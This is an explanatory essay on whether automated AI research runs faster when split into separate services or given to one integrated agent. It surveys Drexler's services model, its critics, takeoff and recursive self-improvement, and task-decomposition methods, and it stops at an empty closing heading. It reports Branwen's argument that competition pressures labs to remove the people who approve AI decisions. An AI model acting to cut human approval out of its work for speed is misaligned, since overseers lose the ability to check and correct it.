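# Does splitting automated AI research into separate services slow it down compared with integrated research agents?

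## Background: how AI research is automated and two ways to organise it

Automated AI research means using AI systems to improve AI systems: proposing changes to a model or its training, writing the code, running the experiments and judging the results. Until about 2025, people did nearly all of this work, using chatbots only for occasional snippets of code. As of late 2026, the leading laboratories give a large part of it to agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools that let them edit files, run programs and act on the results.

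A laboratory that works this way can split research into stages, with a separate system for each stage that passes its output to the next, or it can give one agent a whole project, from idea to result. Splitting the work adds time at every handoff, but it lets the laboratory run parts in parallel, use a specialist for each part, and inspect the work between stages. The choice also matters outside the laboratory, because this research produces better AI, which can do the next round of research.

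### One research cycle

A research cycle is one pass from an idea to a decision about what to try next. Small language models are useful for studying this cycle because a single computer can train one in minutes or hours. A language model is a program with adjustable numbers, millions of them in a small model, and training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers usually score the model by its loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

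Suppose a researcher's idea is that the model learns too slowly at first because the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, starts too low. The code change is a few lines in the training program. For the training run, the computer trains the model twice on the same text, once with the change and once without. In the evaluation, both versions predict text that was not used in training, and the losses are, say, 2.31 with the change and 2.34 without. Training starts from random numbers, so even two runs of the same program give slightly different losses, and the researcher needs several runs of each version to tell whether the change caused the 0.03 difference. The researcher then decides whether to keep the change, drop it, or alter it and test it again.

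The decision about what to try next usually draws on more than the final score. If the loss jumped early in the run and then recovered, the learning rate probably climbed too high, and the next thing to try is a lower peak. Someone who received only the final scores, 2.31 and 2.34, would have no reason to think of lowering the peak.

Research on a large model follows the same pattern but has more steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists designing improvements, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test a change at scale, catching bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and merging the winning ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

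### How much of the cycle AI does in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish delegated research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choice of tasks may account for some of the gain. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

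Agents' success varies a great deal with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. People still do most of the "decide" phase. In September OpenAI wrote that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This may be starting to change. When asked about particular ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

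### Why the length of the cycle matters

Delays in automated AI research can compound, whereas in most industries a slower development process does little more than make the product later. In a hypothetical case where each new generation of a model needs 40 consecutive five-day research cycles, a generation takes 200 days. If the way the laboratory divides the work adds one day to every cycle for passing along results and waiting for them, the generation takes 240 days, which is 20% longer.

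The new model then does research twice as fast, so the work in each cycle falls to two and a half days. If the extra day per cycle remains, the second generation takes 140 days instead of 100, and the third takes 90 instead of 50. The extra day therefore lengthens the first three generations by 20%, 40% and 80%.

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law: the part of a job that does not speed up increasingly limits how fast the whole job can go. The invented case assumes that better models do not shorten the extra day, and that dividing the work does not reduce the forty cycles needed in a row. Both assumptions may well be false. If the extra day shrinks in step with everything else, the penalty stays at 20%. If dividing the work lets the laboratory test many ideas at once, it may need fewer cycles in a row, and the time saved could be several times the time lost. Much of the disagreement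 about how to organise automated research is about these two assumptions.

Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The pace of takeoff is disputed, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the competing terms, including a widely used pair from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2018. In a fast takeoff, advanced AI arrives as something like a breakthrough inside a small group, while in a slow one it comes as a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the wider economy. Christiano also proposed a measurable test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year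 interval in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come near.

### A pipeline and a single agent

A decomposed pipeline divides research into stages, which separate services or agents carry out, passing results to one another. In a pipeline of four agents, for example, the first reads papers and earlier results and writes a one-page proposal. The second turns the proposal into a plan that specifies which models to train, on what data, and with how many repeats. The third writes the code, runs the experiments and saves a table of results, and the fourth writes the paper. A handoff is the passing of work, with any accompanying context, from one stage to the next. An interface is the agreed form of that work, such as the proposal's template or the table's layout.

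This arrangement has several advantages. While the third agent waits for processors on one project, the first can write proposals for the next five. The laboratory can use a different model for each stage, which is useful when success rates differ as much as OpenAI's do. A person can read the proposal before anyone spends money on computing. But the other agents receive the loss curve with the jump in it only if whoever designed the results table thought to include a place for it.

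Systems that run through such stages from idea to paper already produce papers cheaply and in volume. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites The AI Scientist, which produced complete papers for about $15 each, and FARS, which produced 100 papers in 228 continuous hours, or one every 2.3 hours, using about 114 million tokens per paper. Kong and colleagues found that no end-to-end system yet consistently meets the standards of the major conferences and journals, and they warn that early errors can grow in later stages. For instance, generated code may run without trouble while implementing the wrong algorithm, and a later stage that receives only the output will write up the result as if it were sound.

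An integrated agent is one AI system that carries a project through all its stages in a single working context, the text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale test of such an agent. Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't indicate how much faster a real training run would go. The loop has no handoffs, so when a change fails, the same agent picks the next one with the error message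 still in its context.

Researchers at Anthropic fixed the goal and the measure in advance, which removed the hardest decisions from the research cycle. In a project that lasts for days, unlike in a short test, the agent's context also fills up and older material has to be dropped. Agents commonly keep notes in a file on what they tried, the results and what they suspect, and reread them when their context starts afresh. The agent is in effect handing work off to itself, and it loses whatever it left out of the file. An integrated agent therefore still has handoffs, though fewer than separate services have, and it chooses for itself what to write down.

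Real systems mix the two structures. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each agent proposed and tested its own hypotheses, as an integrated agent would, but the agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of agent time in total and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. At OpenAI, a researcher starts an agent, which may start subagents. The first agent is then an orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the parts and merges the results. It holds the project together in one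 context, much like an integrated agent, while handing off the pieces as a pipeline does.

### Services, and improvement without a self

Drexler (2019) made the fullest early case for the divided structure, before any of these systems existed, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed thinking about advanced AI in terms of services. An AI service is an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources, on request. Drexler's example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. The limits apply to the task, not to the knowledge behind it, since a superb translator might need to know a good deal of psychology, history and chemistry. Drexler uses the term comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, for a world in which general AI capability comes from a great many such services, including some that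 develop new services and some that coordinate others.

The word "service" describes what a system does for whoever asks, and leaves open how it works inside. Drexler counted agents as one class of product that provides services, and an agent that accepts the request "make this training code faster", works within a budget and returns the result would qualify. The line between services and integrated agents therefore depends a good deal on how large a task can be and still count as bounded. A single experiment is clearly bounded, a laboratory's whole research programme with no end date is clearly not, and a project of several weeks falls somewhere between.

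Drexler also described how AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself, a process called recursive technology improvement. For example, one service might find a better training algorithm, which a second service uses to train a better coding model. The laboratory then installs that model in the first service, which now searches for algorithms faster. Each system stays fixed while it does its job, but the technology as a whole improves at a growing rate. Drexler pointed to small early examples from 2017, when researchers used automated search to find new learning algorithms and network designs, though people still had to define the search space.

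Recursive self-improvement, the older and more familiar idea, usually means a more concentrated process. Anthropic defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The two ideas are easy to confuse because in both, AI makes better AI, and either could in principle produce a takeoff. Drexler expected that the distributed loop could be very fast, and thought that putting it in a single self-modifying agent would add nothing developers had reason to want.

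## The 2019 dispute: what each side claims

Replies to Drexler's report began to appear within weeks, and they already contained most of the current arguments for and against dividing automated research. None of the participants had seen an AI agent carry out a research project, so they argued from how laboratories, companies and large programs worked, and from what deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data) had achieved by early 2019. Much of the exchange concerned the dangers of advanced AI, but participants also repeatedly discussed whether a collection of services could keep up with one integrated agent.

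### Drexler's case

Drexler describes AI research as already divided among groups of people who work on loosely coupled tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), searching for better network designs and designing chips. He says none of these tasks requires a worker who is good at everything. He expects automation to replace the workers and leave the divisions between their tasks roughly where they are.

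He also objects to starting from an imagined all-purpose system and asking how to divide it. Engineers usually combine working parts instead. For example, a self-driving car that converses with its passengers has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Starting from the parts shifts the burden of justification from dividing a system to merging its components.

Drexler's examples of loose coupling, however, involve whole occupations, such as chip design and benchmark writing. A chip designer can work without following every benchmark, but the stages of a single research cycle depend on each other much more closely, as the learning-rate example showed. His examples don't suggest that those stages are loosely coupled too.

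Drexler also argues that an integrated agent would have to contain the same functions anyway, writing that "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." In engineering design, for example, an agent doing the whole job alone would still have to discuss with the client what to build, turn the client's wishes into a specification, generate candidate designs, simulate and score them, and store the good ones for reuse.

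Drexler treats coordination the same way. If an agent can decide which of its abilities to use next, some mechanism inside it makes that decision, and developers could build that mechanism as another service, which coordinates the others and gives the user a single point of contact. He sketches how it might match tasks to services. A computer can represent both as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. The system then looks for the service whose vector is closest to the task's, and if none is close enough, it passes the task to a service that develops new services.

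This establishes that an integrated agent is no simpler than the services it would replace. It leaves open whether information moves as easily between services as it does within one agent, and the speed comparison depends mostly on that. Matching tasks to services also assumes that someone has already worked out what the tasks are, which is often the difficult part of research.

Drexler's other main evidence comes from organisations. A large company can do things that no individual can, because it employs people with different knowledge. Chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and customer-relations staff train separately, since their subjects have little to do with one another, and they would gain little from merging their daily work. The people who manage them, he says, need only a small part of what the specialists know. He finds a similar pattern inside neural networks. In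 a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, which it chose from a pool of thousands. During training the small networks came to specialise in different aspects of the text, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. (Drexler's critics could use this example too, since nobody told the small networks what to specialise in.)

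The comparison with companies now holds only in part. People specialise partly because no one has time to learn everything, whereas a single language model now has a working knowledge of chemistry, finance and programming. That removes one reason for dividing up the learning. The reasons for dividing up the work remain, because the model still has a limited context and can do only one thing at a time in it.

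In a short aside in his discussion of engineering design, Drexler writes that the degree of integration will be "a matter of convenience", depending on considerations such as how easily engineers can locate a fault or see what each part does. Elsewhere he expects complex services to be neither atomised nor monolithic in structure. He never predicts that small pieces will prevail, and large bounded pieces would still count as services if they turned out to be faster. His position is therefore hard to refute with a timing experiment, and the disagreement becomes one about how large the pieces should be.

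### The reply, premise by premise

The critics Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, agreed with Drexler that AI services would come first, but thought integrated systems would then overtake them. Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues against an earlier proposal in which AI would only give answers and people would act on them, but its argument also bears on Drexler's services.

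Put together, the case for integration rests on six premises:

1. Many complex tasks do not split into subtasks that separate workers can do (Ngo).
2. Where a system does have parts, interfaces that people specify, or can even understand, perform much worse than interfaces the system learns (Ngo).
3. Different tasks need mostly the same abilities, so one system that has those abilities is more efficient than many services that each need their own (Ngo).
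4. The weaker the individual services, the harder it is to combine them into something that competes with a unified agent (Ngo).
5. With enough computing power, a system trained end to end does better than a structured one, although structured systems arrive first (Shah).
6. Competition pushes systems that only advise to become systems that act, and acting also makes them more capable (Branwen).

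Ngo supports the claim that many tasks do not split with the example of writing his own reply. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, he needed nearly all of it in mind while he wrote, and it kept changing as he went. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. The example is persuasive for this kind of work, which includes deciding what a surprising result means but not running the same training program with twenty different random starting points. So even if many tasks do not split, it is unclear how much this matters for a given research project until someone finds out how much of the project is like writing the reply.

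Ngo says that general AI might be modular. He objects to making people specify what each module does and how the modules connect, or even requiring that people can follow it, because we do not understand thinking well enough to design its best internal structure. He adds that Drexler cannot answer this objection by counting any useful computation as a service, since each lobe of the human brain would then be a service too. But Drexler never insisted on interfaces that people write by hand. He allows that components can be distinct and still "deeply integrated" in their algorithms and internal representations. Such integration makes the system harder to inspect, because a person can check a proposal in English much more easily than a list of numbers that two networks have learned to exchange.

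Ngo's prediction about shared abilities has largely held up. He expected that if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to unify them in one system, especially if that system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. General-purpose language models fit this description fairly well. Drexler had a different kind of sharing in mind, in which services call on common components. A driving system might take its model of how children chase balls from data about playgrounds, where this happens far more often than on roads, and a physics system might consult a separate mathematics system. Both kinds of sharing exist now, but the success of general models doesn't settle whether the work should stay in one context. Even if a laboratory runs all four stages of a pipeline on the same model, the agent that writes the code has only the information that the planning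 agent passed to it.

Ngo summarizes his objections as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make individually safe and weak ones are hard to combine competitively. He argues that an overseer able to combine modules for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complicated plans for a long time. Drexler, by contrast, thinks a manager needs only a little of what the specialists know. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. He says they would then disagree about how competitive that split is, which depends on whether such tasks can be divided at all. The orchestrators that laboratories use in 2026 do the overseer's job on the scale of a single project, so the disagreement can now be studied in practice.

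A structured speech recogniser might have one module that turns sound into phonemes, another that turns phonemes into words, and a third that chooses the likeliest sentence. End-to-end training replaces them with one network that goes straight from sound to text, and adjusts the whole network to reduce mistakes in the final text. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the critics, quotes Shah as saying that end-to-end training had already won in computer vision and language processing and was starting to win in robotics. Shah accepts that structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computing. He says that the harder the task, the more data and computing end-to-end training needs before it pulls ahead. At any given time, then, structured systems would handle the hardest tasks. Integrated systems would gradually take these over, and people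 would build new structures for harder ones.

Drexler answers that a general system has no single objective to train towards. He asks what inputs and objective would make one network learn conversation, driving and AI research efficiently, when researchers in 2017 were struggling to transfer learning even between similar video games. This argument has not held up well for general ability, since predicting text turned out to be a single objective that produces a wide range of skills. It still has some force for research projects. To train a system end to end on whole projects, a laboratory has to score each project and adjust the system by the score, and a project that takes a week gives one score a week.

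Branwen's economic argument applies Amdahl's law to people. If a person who approves decisions accounts for half the time each one takes, no improvement in the AI can more than double the speed, and competitors will be tempted to remove the person. Branwen's technical argument is that a system learns faster when it chooses its own data. Suppose training fails above some learning rate, and a researcher wants to locate that point to within 1% of the range. This takes about 100 runs if the settings are fixed in advance, but only about 7 if the researcher picks each setting after seeing the last result, because each run can then halve the remaining range.

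This favours keeping the choice of the next experiment close to the results of the last one. But fewer runs don't always take less time, because the 7 runs have to happen one after another, while the 100 can all happen at once. If a run takes a day and the laboratory has 100 spare machines, the 100 runs finish in one day and the 7 runs take seven.

Branwen also argues that agents match or beat tools because an agent can always choose not to act and so behave as a tool. He calls this a trivial proof, but it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. One could argue for integration in the same way, since an agent that can start subagents can imitate any pipeline, but the option to divide its work would help only if the agent judged well when to use it.

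Branwen's distinction between tools and agents differs from the one between services and integrated agents. He describes Drexler's report as arguing that narrow tool AI will win economically, but Drexler's services can include agents that act. For example, one service could be an agent that writes code and another an agent that runs it on a cluster.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson reads the critics as assuming that AI will come in large natural "lumps", meaning services that cover a wide range of tasks and would be much less efficient if broken up. He compares this with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Most scholars, he says, no longer expect firms to grow that large even without regulation, and economists have studied at length when a firm does better to make something itself and when to buy it. Beginning programmers, he adds, make a similar mistake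 when they overestimate how easy it is to build a large system without internal structure. He complains that the critics treat all this experience as irrelevant because they think AI will be entirely new.

He also replies to Shah's examples that machine learning systems have less visible structure than the systems they replaced, but even the best have a lot of it, and he expects systems of much larger scope to need more. Particular kinds of technology have often become more integrated or less integrated over time, and he sees no general trend.

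How much the history of firms proves here depends on how closely an AI system resembles a firm. Employees of merged companies still have separate memories and need meetings, whereas an agent that takes over the work of two already has in its context everything the two would have had to tell each other. The history of firms may therefore understate the gains from integration in AI. Hanson's point about software is stronger, because in a large unstructured program a change in one place can break something in another, whoever makes the change.

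The critics' position is also more moderate than Hanson describes. He quotes Ngo's remark about interfaces that people can understand, but leaves out Ngo's concession, just before it, that general AI might be modular. Ngo can therefore agree with Hanson's reply that large systems will need structure, though they differ on who should design it.

Hanson also quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who was only mildly persuaded by Drexler. McCluskey doubts that modularity matters as much in machine learning as in ordinary programming, and worries about the time people would spend checking each subtask. But he wonders whether people underrate services, as they once underrated markets, because a decentralised system is harder to picture than a central planner.

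### Three different boundaries

The two sides talk past each other partly because "decomposed" can refer to three different boundaries. Drexler makes a similar distinction when discussing centralisation, noting that how concentrated the organisations are, how closely their tools fit together and how the tasks are structured are "only loosely coupled". A slightly different division suits the question of speed.

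One dispute is whether a laboratory should give a project to one agent or to several. The organisation, model and computers may be the same in both cases, but the project passes through a different number of working contexts.

Another question is whether people specify the interfaces between the parts or the system learns them. This affects how much information is lost at each boundary and how much of what gets through a person can read. Since 2019, a middle case that neither side had in mind has become common, in which one agent writes another a note in ordinary language. Nobody specifies the note's contents and no training run tunes its format to the task, but a person can read it. Its quality depends on how well the first agent guesses what the second will need.

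The last dispute is about whether the parts come from one supplier or many. Buying from another company complicates handoffs with contracts, prices and trade secrets, but it also lets the buyer choose among specialists.

The answers can combine in almost any way, as these examples show.

| Arrangement | Agents on the project | Interfaces | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents passing on a proposal template, a plan and a results table | Several | Specified by people | One |
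| An orchestrator that briefs its subagents in plain text | Several | Written by the agents as they go | One |
| One agent running on a model with thousands of specialised internal networks | One | Learned | One |
| A laboratory that buys its evaluations from outside companies | Several | Specified in a contract | Many |

Most of the 2019 arguments bear on only one of these columns. Ngo's essay example is about the number of agents. His remarks on human-designed modules and Shah's case for end-to-end training are about interfaces. Hanson's evidence from firms is mainly about suppliers, and market power or the cost of complying with regulation can make a supplier large even where integration doesn't improve efficiency. Shah could be right about interfaces and Hanson about suppliers. In that case the industry would consist of many companies, each selling the output of a model whose internal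 structure nobody designed by hand.

### Which premises can evidence settle?

There is already evidence on some of the premises. Branwen's prediction has largely come true in AI research, where agents now run experiments instead of recommending that a person do so. It is also fairly clear that sharing abilities in one model is efficient, at least for training.

Researchers can test the claim about combining weak services by giving the same task to one agent and to a team, with the same budget of tokens and computing, and recording the time taken and the quality of the result. The equal budget matters because a team that uses ten times as much may do better for that reason alone. Researchers can test interfaces in a similar way by keeping the agents fixed and changing only what passes between them.

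Shah's premise is harder to test because it specifies "enough computing power". Whenever a structured system wins, a defender of the premise can reply that the integrated one was still too small. The premise can be tested as a claim about a trend. On a fixed set of tasks, the advantage of structured systems should shrink with each generation of models and eventually reverse. If the advantage stayed the same over several generations, that would be evidence against Shah, and if it grew, the evidence would be strong.

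A few of the arguments are analogies that no experiment will settle. Ngo notes that our only example of general intelligence is a species of individual agents with open-ended goals, while Drexler replies in effect that the most capable things humans have built are organisations. Both points are true of humans, but neither shows whether a research system in 2026 is more like an individual or an organisation. Ngo's forecast that unified agents will eventually overtake services has no date, so slow progress could never refute it.

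The only premise researchers can examine before running any agents is whether tasks can be split. This depends mainly on the project, on which steps need results from others, and on how much information each step needs about the rest.

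## First step: finding out whether a research project can be divided

Two tasks can go to separate workers if each worker can do most of their task without knowing what the other is doing. Most pairs of tasks meet this condition only partly, so dividing a project means finding where the tasks depend on each other little enough to be separated. The methods for doing this come from the study of organisations, software and engineering, and are decades older than AI agents.

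### Strong links and weak links

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Inside, thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

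Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. So once the cubicles in each room have reached about the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures across the building.

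A handoff between two research services loses little if the work behind it has settled and a summary describes it well. In the learning-rate example, the final losses were a poor summary because they left out the early jump.

Simon also showed how much time division can save. Suppose a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar needs only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. The saving depends on each dial having its own test that is accurate regardless of how the other dials are set. Many disagreements about dividing research are over whether the parts of a project can be tested independently in this way.

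### What each part should hide

The computer scientist David Parnas worked out how to divide a program in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a program that takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. If the program is divided by step, the obvious choice, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, then every module depends on how the program stores lines in memory. A programmer who changes the storage has to change them all.

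Parnas instead gave storage its own module. Other modules call it to get a given character of a given line, without relying on how the text is stored, so a change in storage affects only one module. His general rule, called information hiding, is to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them from the others. He thought it was almost always a mistake to start from a flowchart of the steps.

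A pipeline with stages for proposing, planning, coding and evaluating is a division by flowchart, and it can have the same problem. Suppose a project starts cutting text into longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. An evaluation service that compares losses per token would reject a good change. If the interface specifies loss per character of text, the service will work regardless of which tokens the model uses.

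However, somebody has to foresee that the tokens might change. Foreseeing changes is harder in research than in ordinary software, because what changes is often something nobody had thought of as a decision.

### A matrix for a language-model project

A design structure matrix is a table showing which tasks need the output of which other tasks. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) extended Donald Steward's method to projects with hundreds of engineers. Each task has a row and a column, and a mark in a task's row means that it needs the output of the task in that column. Two tasks run in series if only one needs the other's output, can run in parallel if neither does, and are coupled if both do.

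Here is an invented matrix for a project to improve a language model. A real team might well put some of the marks elsewhere.

| This task needs → | Evaluation | Data filtering | Architecture | Optimiser | Training code | Scaling tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation** | – | | | | | |
| **Data filtering** | X | – | | | | |
| **Architecture** | X | | – | X | | X |
| **Optimiser** | X | | X | – | | |
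| **Training code** | | | X | X | – | |
| **Scaling tests** | X | X | | | X | – |

The architecture is the layout of the network, and the optimiser is the rule that turns errors into adjustments during training. The architecture row has three marks because the team needs a metric to compare designs, an optimiser to train them, and scaling tests to check whether the design that performs best in small models still does in larger ones. Data filtering needs the evaluation because the filter must keep the test questions out of the training text.

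To put the tasks in order, the *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* recommends starting with any task whose row is empty, removing it from the table, and repeating. Evaluation goes first, since the team fixes its metric in advance. With evaluation removed, the data filtering row is empty, so that goes second. The procedure then can't continue, because every remaining task depends on another remaining task. The architecture and the optimiser depend on each other, and in a longer loop, the architecture depends on the scaling tests, the scaling tests on the training code, and the training code on the architecture.

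Six tasks therefore don't make six jobs for six agents. They make three: evaluation, data filtering, and a coupled block of four.

Work on a loop has to start with a guess, and engineers call choosing that guess "tearing". The team might assume that architectures will rank the same in large models as in small ones. It can then settle the architecture and optimiser together, write the training code, and run the scaling tests last. The project's serial depth, the longest run of steps that must follow one another, is now four: evaluation, the architecture and optimiser, training code, and scaling tests. Data filtering can be done in parallel.

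If the scaling tests contradict the guess, the team makes another pass. In one of the models that Eppinger and colleagues describe, the matrix contains the probabilities of these repeats. In the simplest case, if each pass takes ten days and has a 30% chance of needing a repeat, the expected time is 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 days. With a 70% chance, it is 33 days.

They also suggest grading the links by strength. A link is strong when the missing information has a large effect and is hard to predict. If the team can forecast the scaling results well, it can start without them, and the link is weak even though the results matter a lot.

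The method's main weakness for research is that somebody has to know about a link in order to mark it. Eppinger and colleagues built their matrix for an engine and transmission component at General Motors from the company's existing description of how it designed the part, and they point out that most product development redesigns something that already exists. A research project has much less history to draw on. The matrix is most reliable for the routine parts of the work, where a team has made the same kind of change many times before.

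### Too many parts or too few

Nobody knows the true structure in advance, so it helps to know which mistake does more harm. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) studies this by simulation. The simulated system has 30 yes-or-no decisions in five true modules of six, with many links within each module and a few between modules. Each decision contributes a random score between 0 and 1, which depends on that decision and the ones linked to it. The system's performance is the average of the 30 scores.

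The simulated designers don't know that there are five modules. They divide the decisions equally among one to thirty teams. In every period, each team picks one of its decisions at random and flips it if that would raise the score of its own part of the system. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each arrangement 100 times.

With the correct five teams, performance levelled off at 0.680. A single team in charge of everything reached 0.663 by the hundredth period. Thirty teams with one decision each did much worse, fluctuating between about 0.565 and 0.575. Three or six teams did about as well as five, with no statistically significant difference.

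The single team was slow because it could try only one change per period, while five teams could try five. It still performed well eventually, reaching 0.685 by the thousandth period. The thirty teams hardly improved after the tenth period, because each team's improvements kept undoing those of others. In this model, too little division slows improvement, and far too much prevents the system from ever performing well. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should err towards integration.

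The conclusion reversed in a version of the simulation where ten firms made no changes of their own and only copied better modules from each other. Too many modules then did less damage than too few. A laboratory that mostly uses off-the-shelf components would be in that position. When the firms both copied and made their own changes, too many modules again did more damage.

I would not put too much weight on the asymmetry between using too few modules and using too many. In the version with copying, performance fell by 0.0059 for each module below the correct number and by 0.0075 for each module above it, which is not a huge difference. Designers of a five-module system can use at most four too few modules but up to twenty-five too many, and the really bad results come from designs with the most extra modules.

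Ethiraj and Levinthal note that they left out how designers choose and revise their modules, and how division affects incentives and coordination. Two of their assumptions also fit AI research badly. The single team tries one change at a time, whereas an integrated agent can start twenty training runs at once, so integration would probably be faster than the simulation suggests. The other assumption disadvantages the small teams, which never check the performance of the whole system before keeping a change. A laboratory would normally test the full model and discard changes that hurt it, which would stop the swings but require many full-scale tests.

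### Which parts of AI research split

Trials of optimiser settings split very well if the metric is fixed. Fifty runs with different settings start from the same code and data, none depends on another's result, and each returns a score. Writing tests for unrelated skills also splits well, as does speeding up separate routines in a program, as long as each routine has its own correctness check.

Choosing which small improvements, or "tricks", to put into one large training run can be very hard to divide into separate tasks. Testing ten tricks one at a time takes ten tests, but there are 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. If the tricks affect one another, the ten separate tests may not identify the best combination, and the team may have to test whole combinations instead.

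Some training tricks affect one another. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network and records their typical spread during training for use afterwards. Each often helps when used alone. Xiang Li and colleagues showed in 2018 that the two together often do worse, because dropout alters the spread only during training, which makes the recorded spread wrong afterwards.

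Another case involves Adam, a widely used optimiser. One way to keep a model's numbers small is to add a penalty for large ones to the loss. With the simplest optimiser, this has the same effect as shrinking every number slightly at each step. Adam, however, scales down the adjustments to numbers whose recent adjustments were large, and it scales down the penalty along with them, so those numbers shrink less than they should. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed this out in 2017 and moved the shrinking out of Adam's calculation. Their version worked better, and the best amount of shrinking depended less on the learning rate, so researchers could tune the two settings more independently.

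Model size can matter as well. Rewarding a model for correct answers teaches it nothing if it is too weak ever to produce one, so a test on a tiny model could make a very valuable method look useless. Many improvements carry over from small models to large ones, but a team can't be sure which until it has tried them on a large model.

A typical project contains both kinds of work. It makes sense to spread the trials over many agents and then have one agent decide what goes into the large run, using all the results, including the full training curves.

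### Are the links sparse by nature?

How much of AI research splits in the long run depends partly on why tasks look separate. Drexler expects broad AI systems to reflect "the natural structure of complex tasks". He thinks there are few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and that this has nothing to do with the limits of human minds. Shah, by contrast, suspects that people solve large problems in a structured way because they lack the memory and computing power to do anything else. He says academics who work in two fields often carry useful ideas from one to the other, but admits that he doesn't know how to argue the point further.

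Simon raised the same puzzle in 1962. People may be able to understand the world because it consists of nearly separate parts, or it may only look that way because they fail to notice whatever can't be separated. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, since complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable smaller ones. But he attributed the limits on interaction in organisations to the fact that a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Some boundaries between departments exist for that reason, and an AI system that can read every team's notes in a few minutes needs them less.

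Evidence from engineering doesn't settle whether a research project can be divided. Eppinger and colleagues cite work at NASA on a spacecraft antenna with over 50 related design tasks, which fell into a few groups of 5 to 20 tasks each. But people had drawn up the list of tasks and recorded the links they knew about, so the groups may not reflect the project's natural structure.

Drexler's position is convincing for whole fields. It is weaker within a single AI project, where the data, architecture and optimiser all act on the same network and have many known interactions. The Adam example also suggests that neither side is completely right, because Loshchilov and Hutter weakened an interaction by redesigning the method. If AI systems get good at this kind of redesign, research could become easier to divide over time, even if Shah is right about why it looks divisible now.

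### A cut in the wrong place

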